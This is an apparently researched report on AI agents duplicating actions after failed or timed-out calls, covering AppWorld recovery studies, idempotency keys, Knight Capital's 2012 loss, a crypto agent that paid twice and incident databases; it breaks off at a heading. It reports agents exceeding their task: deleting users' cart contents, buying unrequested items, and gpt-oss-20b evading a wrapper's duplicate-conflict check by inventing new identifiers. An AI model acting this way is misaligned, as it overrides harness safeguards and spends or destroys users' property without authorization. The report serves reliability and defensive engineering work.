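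Issuing a write again isn't always harmful, so Trofimov and Novikov drew a random sample of 200 cases, half from models released before 2025 and half from newer ones. They replayed each run and saved the apps' databases before the failed program, right after it and at the end of the run. Comparing the first two copies showed whether a write had taken effect, and comparing the last two showed what the agent did about it.

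Two language models then labeled each case by whether the agent had made any change the task didn't allow. Putting a different product in the cart didn't count as harm, but buying the wrong product did. The two models gave the same label in 169 of the 200 cases, and the researchers used the databases to settle the rest. One researcher also labeled 60 of the undisputed cases without seeing the models' labels and reached the same answer in 59, so the labels seem fairly reliable.

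Trofimov and Novikov used the databases to confirm a partial execution in 145 cases, and they could tell whether harm followed in 143 of these. Harm followed in 30. In 20 of the 30, the agent duplicated something. In four, it deleted something the user already had, such as the contents of a cart. In the other six, it created a new but incorrect record, for example by ordering a product nobody had asked for or by saving the text of a message as a street address. None of the 30 agents had fixed the harm by the end of the run.

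Harm occurred in 30 of the 143 sampled cases, a raw rate of 21%. Trofimov and Novikov estimate a rate of 24.6% for the whole collection, with a 95% interval of 15.6% to 34.4%. The estimate is higher than the raw rate because harm was more common among older models (18 of 61 cases, against 12 of 82 for newer ones), and older models make up almost three quarters of the collection. Scaling up the sample in this way gives about one harmful recovery per 45 runs.

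The true number could be higher. In 48 other cases, the databases showed no trace of the earlier write, but the researchers could still judge what the agent did next. It did harm in 20 of these cases, mostly involving file, mail or payment apps, which the saved databases covered only partly. But a wrong new write may be a planning error that the agent would have made even if its program had worked.

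| Model | Confirmed cases | Harmful | Duplication | Deletion | Wrong new write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 24 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Four other models | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The table is weak evidence about current agents. One small model, gpt-oss-20b, supplied 77 of the 143 cases, all from a single setup. Nineteen of the other 66 cases were harmful, so the problem isn't limited to that model, but most of those came from models that are now old. Only nine of the 200 sampled cases used a model from 2026. The strongest models in LIMBO nearly always checked the service's records after a timeout, and they may be just as careful after an error in their own code, but this sample is too small to tell.

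Nearly all the confirmed cases also come from one simulated shop. The study still shows that ordinary bugs in an agent's code can produce lasting duplicates, and that they did so fairly often in these runs.

### What a detector of repeated calls misses

An obvious safeguard is to watch for repeated calls. Trofimov and Novikov tested a rule that raises an alert when the agent's next program calls the same function as a write that had already succeeded, provided that function creates or adds something. The rule ignores the details of the call, so it would catch the repeated mug order even if the agent had changed the quantity.

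The AppWorld study tested the rule on 195 cases, including the unconfirmed ones. Of the 195, 51 were harmful, and 28 of those were duplications. The rule found 21 of the 28 duplications (75%), but these were only 41% of all the harmful cases. About nine in ten of its alerts were correct.

The rule missed 30 harmful cases. Of these, 23 were deletions or wrong new writes, which no tuning of the rule would catch because they don't repeat an earlier action. The other seven were duplications that a broader rule might have found. This rule checked only the first program after the failure, and only functions that the failed program had already used successfully.

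Among the models from 2025 and 2026, duplications made up only a quarter of the harm, and the rule found 15% of it. Most of those cases came from gpt-oss-20b, so this doesn't show that newer models duplicate less.

Trofimov and Novikov recommend comparing the final state of the apps with the task instead. For the mugs, a program could check that the user ends up with one order for two mugs and that nothing else has changed. This would catch all three kinds of harm, although someone has to work out what each task allows. Their earlier paper, *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), lists eight ways in which successful tool calls can add up to a bad result. In one example, an agent booking a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros makes two bookings that both succeed but together exceed the budget. The list includes duplicated effects, but it doesn't cover the deletions and wrong new writes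 in AppWorld because they are mistakes about the task itself.

### Keys chosen by the model

Idempotency keys should work well for the 20 duplications, since the shop could ignore a second request to add the same mugs, but only if someone gives that request the same key as the first.

Trofimov and Novikov first left this to the model. They replayed 17 cases, ten of which had originally ended in harm, up to the failure and let gpt-oss-20b continue from there. The model could send each write through a wrapper with an identifier attached. If an identifier was repeated, the wrapper returned the stored result, or reported a conflict if the details had changed, much as Stripe does with its keys.

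Harm followed in six of the 17 cases without the wrapper and in five with it. The model had made 503 of its 823 write requests outside the wrapper, so the researchers also tried rejecting those requests. This blocked every write that bypassed the wrapper, but harm still followed in seven cases. With so few cases, these differences mean little.

The wrapper failed because the model gave repeated actions new identifiers. In another version of the test, the researchers filled in the correct identifiers for the calls in the failed program. Three times, the model tried to repeat finished work and the wrapper reported a conflict. Each time, the model got past the conflict by making up a new identifier.

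The pilot used one small model and one prompt, so a better prompt might improve the result. Trofimov and Novikov conclude only that a harness shouldn't rely on the model's identifiers alone.

### Why agents in LIMBO kept their keys

This pilot seems to contradict LIMBO, where agents nearly always kept a key once they had used one. Two other experiments fall in between.

| Experiment | What the agent had to do | Did it reuse the original key? |
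|---|---|---|
| AppWorld pilot | Rewrite a program after an error | Not reliably |
| Rubicon | Recover after a crash | No in 29 of 66 recoveries |
| RetryBench | Make one decision after a timeout | Two models always; a third sometimes |
| LIMBO | Repeat a late write after a timeout | Yes in 432 of 434 retries that had a key to reuse |

The most likely explanation is that agents in LIMBO repeated a single call, while agents in AppWorld wrote a new program. A LIMBO agent could copy the key from the original call, which was still in its conversation. In AppWorld, the new program might put the calls in a different order, change their details or move them into a loop, so the agent had to work out which new call repeated the old action before it could reuse a key.

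The model probably matters too. LIMBO tested keys mostly on frontier models, while gpt-oss-20b is small enough to run locally. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Trofimov and Novikov describe the models in Rubicon as stronger than theirs, and those models changed the key in 44% of recoveries. The crash may also have contributed, since the agent might not have had the original key to copy if it restarted without its earlier conversation. Rubicon proposes that the harness should manage the identifier, which would solve the problem whether the model or the crash caused it.

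RetryBench, which Trofimov and Novikov also cite as evidence that models change keys, has results more favorable to the models than their citation suggests. In it, Liu and colleagues told each model that a request, such as one to publish a software release, had timed out. The prompt gave the original key and explained that repeating the request with it was safe. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra reused the key in all 40 decisions under every wording. GPT-5.6 Luna did too, as long as the prompt showed no other key.

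Liu and colleagues then added one line showing an invalid key. When the line called it an "Alternative key string", Luna still used the original key in 39 of 40 decisions. When the line called it a "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the original in only 10 of 40, retried with the invalid key in 11, and left the matter unresolved in 19. Each retry with the invalid key would have caused a duplicate unless the original request had permanently failed. Three similar phrases had much the same effect, with Luna using the original key in 27 of 120 decisions.

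Luna never made up a key in these tests. Its mistake was choosing the wrong one of two keys it could see, which is easier to fix than the behavior in the AppWorld pilot. An agent that handles several orders could still have several keys in its conversation, so tool developers should label them carefully. Too strong a warning can also cause failures. When the line described the extra key as unrelated and "not a recommendation", Luna never used it, but it also failed to complete 18 of the 40 requests it could have safely repeated.

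In a separate test without keys, Liu and colleagues also found that two models retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list of possible actions. They switched off the models' reasoning in all these tests, whereas Li used the providers' default settings, so LIMBO's agents may have been less sensitive to wording.

The four experiments differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters. A useful next test would be to run LIMBO's tasks with the same models but have them write programs, which would separate the effect of rewriting code from the effect of the model.

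### Keys computed from the call

A harness can compute the key from the call itself instead of relying on the model. Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper that combines the agent's identity, the action's type and details, and a time slot into one key. Two identical calls in the same slot get the same key, even if the agent has rewritten the code around them.

Trofimov and Novikov checked how such keys, without a time slot, would have worked in AppWorld, but did not run them live. The 30 harmful recoveries contained 132 harmful writes. For each write, they searched the same run for an earlier successful call with the same details.

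Exact matching would have caught 96 of the 113 duplicated writes. Most of the others came from one task in which gpt-oss-20b kept saving the same address under new names. A looser key that ignored the name and street would have caught those too, but it would have treated any two addresses as the same, so a user could not have saved both a home and a work address.

The keys would have matched every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 recoveries, depending on how loosely they compared calls. They would not have fully prevented any of the six cases with a wrong new write, because the wrong order had no earlier order to match. These figures are upper limits, since an agent whose call is refused can change the details and try again, as gpt-oss-20b did with its identifiers.

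The same keys would have matched at least 250 writes that the task required, across 30 cases. In 23 of those cases, the agent had done no harm. For example, an agent might empty the cart after the shop rejects an order and then need to add the same product again. A harness using these keys would return the stored success message without adding the product, and the agent would try to order from an empty cart.

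The required writes that matched were all calls to two cart functions. A harness could exempt both functions, but then nothing would stop the agent from putting four mugs in the cart.

The time slot in Mansoor and colleagues' key doesn't reliably separate accidental repeats from intended ones. With ten-minute slots, an agent that adds the mugs at 9:58 and reruns its program at 10:01 gets a new key and adds them twice. An agent that adds the mugs at 10:01, empties the cart at 10:02 and adds them again at 10:04 gets the same key both times, so the harness blocks a write the agent needs. Shorter slots would block fewer needed writes but allow more duplicates.

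*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a key that identifies the intended action and includes enough version information to tell different work apart. For the cart, the version could be a number that goes up each time someone empties it. A rerun of the failed program would then carry the old number and have no effect, while a new request to add mugs to the emptied cart would carry the new number. This should work for the mugs, but a developer has to find the right rule for every tool. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that no controlled experiment has shown any one design to be reliable across different kinds of work.

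A harness could instead hold back all of a program's writes until it has run to the end. An error on the third line would then leave the cart empty, and rerunning the whole program would be correct. Trofimov and Novikov mention this as a classic solution but didn't test it. It is harder when a program needs the result of one write, such as an order number, before it can make the next.

Cleaning up after the failure is riskier. An agent that empties the cart to start over also removes anything the user had already put there, and gpt-oss-20b did this in three cases. Trofimov and Novikov therefore recommend limiting what an agent may write during a recovery. A harness could, for example, block it from deleting anything that existed before the run.

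### Preventing a duplicate without knowing what happened

An idempotency key that works perfectly prevents a second execution, but it doesn't show the user whether the first one happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu measured the difference between preventing a duplicate and knowing whether the original action happened.

Xu's full harness records each action before sending it, attaches a fixed key, and checks with the service after a restart to see which actions took effect. In 200 crashes and replayed requests, it never repeated an action, while each of three simpler harnesses did so in 117 of them. The comparison somewhat overstates the harm because Xu counted every repeated operation, including updating a ticket to the same value twice. Such updates made up about half of the repeats in a later test with lost and delayed replies.

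When the harness asked the service what had happened after a crash, it found the answer every time. Without that step, it still avoided duplicates but couldn't determine the outcome in any of 100 crashes. An operator would then know that a customer had received at most one alert, but not whether the customer had received any.

With these protections, the harness completed 42 actions a second on Linux, compared with 319 for the simplest version. Even 42 a second is far more than most agents need, because a model can take several seconds to choose each action. A more serious drawback is that the harness does not mark an action as finished until it has saved a record of it. When Xu caused record-saving to fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved, even though the actions themselves may have succeeded.

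Xu's study is a preprint based on 24 constructed cases, and Xu built both the harness and the simulated service. It is good evidence that preventing duplicates and establishing what happened are separate problems, but it doesn't show how often either problem occurs in practice.

A saved record is also needed to prevent duplicates when more than one supplier can do the job. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) describes 60 tests in which a harness restarted and could choose between suppliers of the same service. All 60 ended with a report of success, but 25 contained duplicates. If the harness kept its record only in memory, it could lose the record of which supplier it had used and send the request to another one. A key can't prevent that duplicate, because the new supplier has never received the key. If the harness saved its record, it returned to the original supplier, but that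 supplier could still execute the request twice if it didn't detect repeats. There were no duplicates when the harness saved its record and the supplier detected repeats.

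## Repeated transactions with real money: Knight Capital in 2012 and payment agents in 2026

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 when one of its programs kept placing orders for customers whose requests it had already filled. The program was ordinary trading software with no language model, but the case is a useful comparison because an agent's loop can fail in the same way and a regulator investigated the failure and published the details.

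### How Knight's program lost count

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed stocks. Its SMARS program split each customer's order, known as the parent order, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. For a parent order of 1,000 shares, it might send ten child orders of 100 shares each and then stop.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the fault back to 2003, when Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was full.

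In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on August 1. The code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician installing it missed one of the eight SMARS servers, and nobody checked the work.

On August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the same setting started Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid succession regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but it didn't pass this on to SMARS.

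The faulty code turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million executions in about 45 minutes, or roughly 19,000 per order, for over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other stock it didn't own. It lost $460 million on these positions and paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

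### Missed warnings and a harmful repair

Knight had a chance to prevent all of this before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails mentioning SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. Their monitoring tool showed trades only after they happened, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where they came from.

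Knight's engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The previous version was the problem, so those servers started running Power Peg too, though rolling back is a sensible response to most faulty releases. SMARS stayed connected to the market while the engineers looked for the cause. Disconnecting it first would have limited the loss, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so.

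In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

### Limits that act before the order

The SEC's Rule 15c3-5 already covered such failures. Since July 2011, it had required brokers with direct access to the market to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, as well as erroneous orders, including apparent duplicates. The SEC (2013) described the Knight case as its first enforcement action under this rule.

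Most of Knight's checks ran before orders reached SMARS, but the repetition started inside it. Each parent order looked normal on the way in. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Agent developers face the same problem when software beneath the model retries a call, because a check on the model's own calls will record only one.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but nothing enforced it. These positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at that limit would have triggered almost immediately. At that rate, even a $200 million limit would have ended the trading in about a minute and a half.

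Power Peg is close to what Hou and colleagues call an infinite agentic loop. Its only exit depended on a count it no longer received, and it had no separate limit on the number of orders. An agent could have the same problem if its harness dropped its purchase confirmations or if compaction removed them from the conversation.

Idempotency keys on the child orders wouldn't have helped Knight, because each child order was a new order, much as each deletion in Summer Yue's inbox was a new action. Knight needed a check that compared the total of the child orders with what the customer had asked for.

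The comparison is weaker on speed, because an agent that takes five seconds to choose each action would place only 540 orders in 45 minutes. A model might also detect that something was wrong, which Power Peg couldn't do. But if an agent writes a trading script and runs it, the script can place orders as fast as Knight's program did.

### An agent that paid twice

On April 30, 2026, an agent repeated a small payment with real money. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (Yin, 2026) describes the system involved, in which agents move digital currency on public blockchains. One agent was supposed to exchange 200 USDT, a token meant to be worth one dollar, for bitcoin every day. The system's payment component reported that the exchange had failed, so the agent tried again. Both attempts went through, three minutes apart, and the agent spent 400 USDT.

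The extra 200 USDT bought bitcoin that the owner could sell again, so it wasn't lost outright. But the owner paid extra fees and, until selling the extra bitcoin, carried twice the intended risk of a fall in the price.

Yin's remedy is a rule that an agent may not repeat a payment until it has checked the ledger and confirmed that the first attempt had no effect. The rule would have prevented the duplicate here, because the first payment had gone through. Yin counts no duplicates in 87 runs of the daily purchase, apparently leaving out the one in April. But this caution also led the agent to hand the decision to a person in 28 of those runs, the same number that ended in success.

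Checking the ledger can also miss a payment that has not been recorded yet, as in Li's late commits. Ethereum, which carried both payments, offers stronger protection because each transaction from an account has a sequence number and the network executes only one transaction per number. If the agent had reused the first payment's number for the retry, only one of the two payments could have taken effect.

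### The trigger that arrived twice

A day later, Yin's system received the same instruction twice. TradingView, a charting service that can send alerts to other programs, sent a message to start a portfolio rebalance. The system accepted it and began rebalancing, but a server in between reported to TradingView that the delivery had failed. Eight seconds later, TradingView sent an identical message.

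To rebalance a portfolio, an agent buys and sells until each holding is back at its target share. Suppose a user wants half of a $2,000 portfolio in bitcoin, and the bitcoin is now worth $1,200. The agent sells $200 of it. If a second run starts after that sale has gone through, the bitcoin is already at its $1,000 target and the agent does nothing. But if the second run starts eight seconds after the first, the agent may read the old balance and sell another $200, which leaves $800 in bitcoin. The holding is then $200 below its target instead of $200 above it, and the user has paid fees twice.

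According to Yin, the system might instead have rejected the second message because a run was already in progress. TradingView would then have recorded a failure for a rebalance that was going ahead. Yin reports no loss from the incident but doesn't make clear what the second message did.

Yin added a duplicate check the same day. The system computes a short fingerprint for each incoming message from the sender's identity and the message's exact bytes, and stores it with the system's reply. If a message with the same fingerprint arrives within 30 seconds, the system resends the stored reply without starting anything new. Most of the writes in Li's redelivery tests lacked this protection.

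The check catches the repeat that prompted it, but similar ones can get past it:

| What happens | Does the check stop the repeat? |
|---|---|
| TradingView resends the same message after 8 seconds | Yes |
| TradingView resends the same message after 45 seconds | No, because the 30 seconds are over |
| TradingView resends the message after 8 seconds with a new timestamp in it | No, because the fingerprint is different |
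| The message arrives once, but the agent makes the payment twice | No, because the check covers only incoming messages |

The April 30 duplicate is a real example of the last row. The 45-second repeat is plausible because the stored reply travels back through the same faulty server. If that server reports another failure, TradingView may wait longer and try again.

Extending the window to a day would catch late repeats but could also block wanted actions, as could a longer time slot in Mansoor and colleagues' keys. If every alert contains only the word "rebalance", a genuine afternoon alert looks the same as the morning one. An idempotency key from the sender would distinguish them.

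Yin proves that a system with this check and six other rules has execution fidelity, which means that each session either leaves the ledger unchanged or executes exactly the transaction the agent displayed beforehand, once. Yin acknowledges that the proof covers only one session at a time. A message resent after 45 seconds opens a new session, so the user can pay twice even though both sessions satisfy the theorem.

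### Has an agent bought twice for a customer?

There seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of an agent buying the same thing twice for an ordinary customer. The April 30 payment comes closest, but the money was in the operator's own wallet. Outsiders also can't confirm what happened, because Yin withholds the transaction records to avoid exposing the wallet's whole history.

The AI Incident Database lists an unwanted purchase from 2025. A Washington Post journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for $31 without the journalist's approval. A duplicate check would not have stopped the purchase, because Operator made it only once.

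Warnings are easier to find than incidents. The Consumer Bankers Association, an American trade group, has said that agents could overwhelm the dispute system if they order the wrong products or duplicate purchases, according to Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk*. Chargebacks911, which sells dispute services to merchants, has also issued a warning. Both are predictions from organizations with an interest in the subject and shouldn't count as incidents.

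Few agents have been buying things, which is one likely reason for the lack of cases. Fortune (2026) reported limited adoption in April. Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026) reports that Matt Maher of the research firm M7 Innovations told a conference in June that customers still couldn't easily have an agent complete a purchase, partly because retailers had tried to block outside agents.

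Customers may also have been the only ones to notice some duplicates. A customer who receives two parcels will often return one. If they complain to their bank instead, the complaint may look like any other about a double charge.

### Who pays for the second shirt?

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy one $30 shirt, and the agent orders it a second time after a timeout. The loss is small if the retailer accepts a return, but if the retailer refuses, the customer has to show that the second order was a mistake.

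Connecting a charge with the task a user gave an agent may be difficult even if every company involved kept accurate records. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026), which Fortune republished in August, gives the example of an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it only to look for one. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge, but nothing in these records connects the charge with the task. The same is true when an agent places an order twice, and a double order looks less suspicious because many people buy two shirts.

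The customer could ask for a chargeback, in which the bank that issued the card takes the money back from the merchant. According to *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, an article by the software vendor TinyFish, this process checks whether the cardholder authorized the transaction. That check doesn't fit the second shirt, because the customer authorized the agent to buy a shirt, but only one. Card networks also let customers dispute a charge that a merchant processed twice, but here the merchant received two orders and processed each once. TinyFish found no dispute category for agents' mistakes in the public guides of Visa or Mastercard.

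American law on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, such as debit card payments, doesn't help the customer much either. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, the law presumes that a transfer is authorized if the consumer gave an agent the credentials to pay, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. Goodwin considers the question between customers and their banks largely settled. In *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, the law firm FBT Gibbons is less certain. It describes the same result as the current interpretation of a rule written before such agents existed, and notes that the responsible regulator hasn't addressed the problem directly.

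Visa's rules, as quoted by TinyFish, also make the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Mastercard's public rules didn't mention agents as of April 2026, according to FBT Gibbons. So if the retailer won't take the second shirt back, the customer will probably have to pay for it.

### What the payment networks offer

Visa says its Payment Passkeys, which customers use to approve AI agents' payments, link each transaction to a verified user and an explicit instruction. A separate system, the Trusted Agent Protocol, lets merchants recognize approved agents and can reject a payment that exceeds the customer's limits.

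These measures help against impostors and overspending, but a repeated order can pass all of them. The agent is genuine both times, and two $30 shirts fit within a $100 limit. In a narrower design from Stripe and OpenAI, the agent gets a payment token valid only for one merchant and one cart total. A second order for the same shirt would match both, so the token would prevent the repeat only if it were single-use.

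Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates records of the limits that a customer approved and of what each company saw. Luitel points out that the protocol doesn't specify who bears a loss. He proposes giving every task its own reference, which would be included in each request and in all the companies' records. The retailer would check each purchase against the rule that the customer approved for that task. If the rule allowed one shirt and the retailer counted the purchases made under the reference, it could refuse a second order and avoid a dispute.

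The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep records of what they do. According to Luitel, it wouldn't expressly require records that connect different companies' systems.

American Express is the only one of these companies to have promised to cover the customer's loss. In April 2026 it announced protection for purchases in which an agent departs from the customer's request. Payments Dive reported that the company claimed to be the first among its peers to do so. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* limits the protection to registered agents that have sent the company the customer's confirmed instruction. The customer must first try to return the goods, if possible. American Express may turn down a claim if the instruction was subjective, such as a request for something "really nice". A claim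 for a second shirt should be straightforward if the instruction said to buy one. However, according to the page, the protection will apply "in the future", and the rules for registering agents were still unfinished.

None of this applies if the agent pays outside the card networks. FBT Gibbons gives the example of x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an agent pay a website instantly in digital currency. It has no chargebacks, so a customer whose agent paid twice would have to ask the seller for a refund.

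## How often such incidents are reported

The lack of documented double purchases by customers' agents could mean that such purchases are rare or that people don't report them. Calculating a rate would settle the question, but that requires knowing both the number of incidents and the number of agent runs that could have caused one.

The count of runs has to leave out those that couldn't have done any harm. An agent that only searches the web can't send a duplicate email, however often it fails. If 50 duplicate emails come to light in a year, the rate is one in 2,000 if agents sent mail in 100,000 runs that year, but one in a million if they sent mail in 50 million.

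No public source seems to have both counts for agents in ordinary use. Yin's payment system comes closest, with no duplicates in 87 runs of a daily purchase, although that apparently leaves out the one in April. Even if the count of zero is right, a true rate of 3.4% would still give a 5% chance of seeing no duplicates in 87 independent runs. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 runs without a duplicate.

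### Khan's catalogue of budget overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) has the best count of incidents, but does not give the total number of runs. It lists 63 confirmed cases, from 21 open-source projects, in which agents spent more than their users intended between 2023 and April 2026. Khan quotes a public GitHub report for each case. The largest loss, about $2,150, makes up much of the total loss.

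Another 47 entries are not confirmed incidents. Most are maintainers' admissions that their software lacks a working spending limit, or users' requests for one. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries, but that total includes unconfirmed entries, so some of the 27 may not describe an actual overrun. The grouping is also uncertain, because a second person who sorted the entries independently agreed only moderately with the first (0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

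Khan's sample can't be used to estimate how often such incidents occur, because it favors projects where overspending was already a concern. Khan started with popular agent projects on GitHub and kept only those that offered a budget or token limit or had an issue whose title mentioned runaway spending. Khan then searched the projects' issues for words such as "infinite loop", "recursion" and "runaway", which probably raised the share of loops among the entries. Khan acknowledges the selection problem and claims only that overruns keep happening in independently developed projects.

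As a check, Khan also took 20 projects ranked by popularity, without requiring any sign of overspending. Khan collected 3,461 issues from them, looked at the text of 186, and found 63 possible cases (the same number by coincidence) in 12 of the projects. For most of these cases, the only evidence is the issue's title and first comment. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that overruns are peculiar to the first sample. It still doesn't give a rate, because it doesn't account for how many times each project was run.

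The yearly figures are also hard to interpret. The catalogue has 18 entries for 2023, 25 for 2024, 52 for 2025 and 15 for the first four months of 2026. More people were using agents each year, so the risk per run could have fallen even when the number of entries rose.

The number of entries also understates how many people had the problem. Only two entries concern Claude Code, and both describe a loop in which the program kept compacting its conversation. One refers to at least ten similar reports from August to December 2025. In the other, a user spent $235 in four days.

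These counts cover only overspending, which is part of this report's subject. A retry loop that makes paid model calls runs up a bill but may never send a message or place an order. An agent that emails a customer twice costs almost nothing extra and would never appear in such a catalogue.

### Flaws in 47 of 6,549 projects

Hou and colleagues searched projects' code instead of users' complaints, which avoids Khan's selection problem. Their program examined 6,549 agent projects and reported 74 suspected loops without an effective limit. Human reviewers confirmed 68 of these in 47 projects, about 0.7% of those examined.

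The 0.7% is the share of projects with a flaw in their code, not a measure of how often anything went wrong. One confirmed flaw is in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA published. If the model returns an empty answer, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" and asks again, with no limit on attempts. If the model rarely returns an empty answer and usually gives a proper one when asked again, the program could run for years without trouble.

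The true share of flawed projects is probably higher. To look for missed cases, Hou and colleagues ran two general AI tools on 264 projects in which their own program had already flagged something suspicious. They checked the places that only the AI tools had flagged and found seven more flaws. The other 6,285 projects didn't get this second check. The program also covers only Python projects built with eight common frameworks.

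Unlimited retries were narrowly the most common pattern, accounting for 17 of the 68 flaws (25%), about the same share as in Khan's catalogue. The two collections measure different things, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but both suggest that retries are a good place for developers to look first.

Hou and colleagues name repeated external side effects as one of the dangers of such loops, but their results don't count them. They sort the flaws by four possible impacts, and a flaw can have more than one:

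| Possible impact | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Running up the cost of model calls | 65 |
| Tying up the model service | 65 |
| Filling the model's context | 19 |
| Using up an outside tool's rate limit | 5 |

The last row is the closest to a repeated external action, but the calls that use up a limit could all be searches. The table therefore can't show how many of the projects could send the same email or open the same ticket endlessly. Checking which of the 68 loops contain a write operation would settle this.

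### Why 95 failed runs changed nothing outside

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. None of the runs changed a shared or third-party system.

The runs came from tests in which agents answered questions or wrote programs in a sandbox, so they are not evidence that failing agents are harmless. An agent that has to find nearby gyms, for example, doesn't need to buy a membership. Wang and colleagues make the same point and say that studying real-world harm would require different tests.

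Agents repeated earlier steps in 33 of these 95 runs. Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so this doesn't show how often agents repeat themselves in general. Claude, Anthropic's model, labeled the runs, and Wang and colleagues hadn't yet measured how well its labels agree with people's.

In a system called Magentic-One, detecting a loop didn't necessarily end it. The coordinating agent kept a record of progress, which often flagged a loop. The agent then made a new plan but kept the mistaken assumption that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form.

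The study also shows that a collection of failures can record the wrong cause. In 26 of 58 Magentic-One runs in one collection, the model provider's content filter crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labeled the runs blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25. Wang and colleagues found this with a simple text search, so it doesn't depend on Claude's labels. Readers of public incidents can make the same mistake, as some did when they blamed a model for Gemini CLI's label loop.

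Tests that let agents change simulated accounts provide both counts. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* estimated about one harmful recovery per 45 runs. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* found that agents caused a duplicate in 41.3% of the runs in which they mishandled a deliberately introduced fault. Not every careless retry in those tests did damage, because an app might refuse the second request or the repeat might change nothing.

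Runaway repetition seems much rarer in such tests. Fewer than 1% of the runs in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* reached the limit of 70 steps, as an agent stuck in a loop normally would. But a loop inside a single command would count as one step, so an agent that behaved like Summer Yue's could stay under the limit. The tasks also end, unlike a job such as monitoring a mailbox all year. These rates can't be applied to ordinary use, where faults and tasks are different.

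### What the incident databases record

Two public databases seem like obvious places to count real incidents: the AI Incident Database, which editors maintain, and the OECD's monitor, which automatically collects incidents from news reports.

Web searches on December 4, 2026, for repeated messages and duplicate purchases found no entry in either database about Chris Boyd's 500 messages. This is weak evidence that no entry exists, because a search engine can miss entries. The searches also didn't cover commits or bills, so they don't show how many such incidents either database contains.

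The closest match to a duplicate purchase is *Incident 1028* in the AI Incident Database, in which the AI agent Operator ordered groceries without approval, but only once. For repeated messages, the database has an entry on AkiraBot, a program that posted AI-written spam on 80,000 websites, according to one headline in the entry. The people running AkiraBot intended it to post the spam, so counting every spam entry would mix deliberate repetition with accidental repetition.

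The AI Incident Database classifies the AkiraBot case by features such as whether the harm was intentional and whether it happened after the system's release. These features don't separate repetition from other accidents. An agent that sends 500 messages by mistake and one that deletes a folder of family photos would both count as unintentional and after release. Someone would have to read the descriptions to find the repeated actions, and news reports may omit whether the agent performed one action many times or many different ones.

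Serious break-ins and losses feature prominently in the AI Incident Database's entries on agents. As of November 28, 2026, its *AI agent systems* page opened with a spying campaign that used Claude Code and three cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems during tests. Further down, it listed the deletion of databases and of a folder containing 15 years of family photos. Forty-five unwanted comments on two pull requests would look trivial next to these, and journalists would have little reason to write about them.

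The AI Incident Database doesn't list a new case separately if it has the same causes, harms and AI system as an earlier one. The editors treat it as a "variant" of the earlier incident, so ten similar message floods could appear as one incident. Variants don't need earlier coverage elsewhere, so the database could include more small cases this way if people submitted them.

A count for a recent period would also be incomplete, because incidents can be added months late. The database's entry on Yue's emails dates from June 18, 2026, nearly four months after the deletions.

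The OECD's monitor is faster, but it can record a general warning as an incident. OECD's *AI Agents Cause Unauthorized Actions and Security Risks in Enterprises* (2026), an entry from March, describes agents that deleted emails and made unauthorized credit card purchases. The summary doesn't give the number of purchases or indicate whether any were repeats. The deleted emails may be Yue's, which already had an OECD entry from February. If so, a count of entries would include that event twice. It would also treat all the purchases as one incident.

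### How one message flood became several

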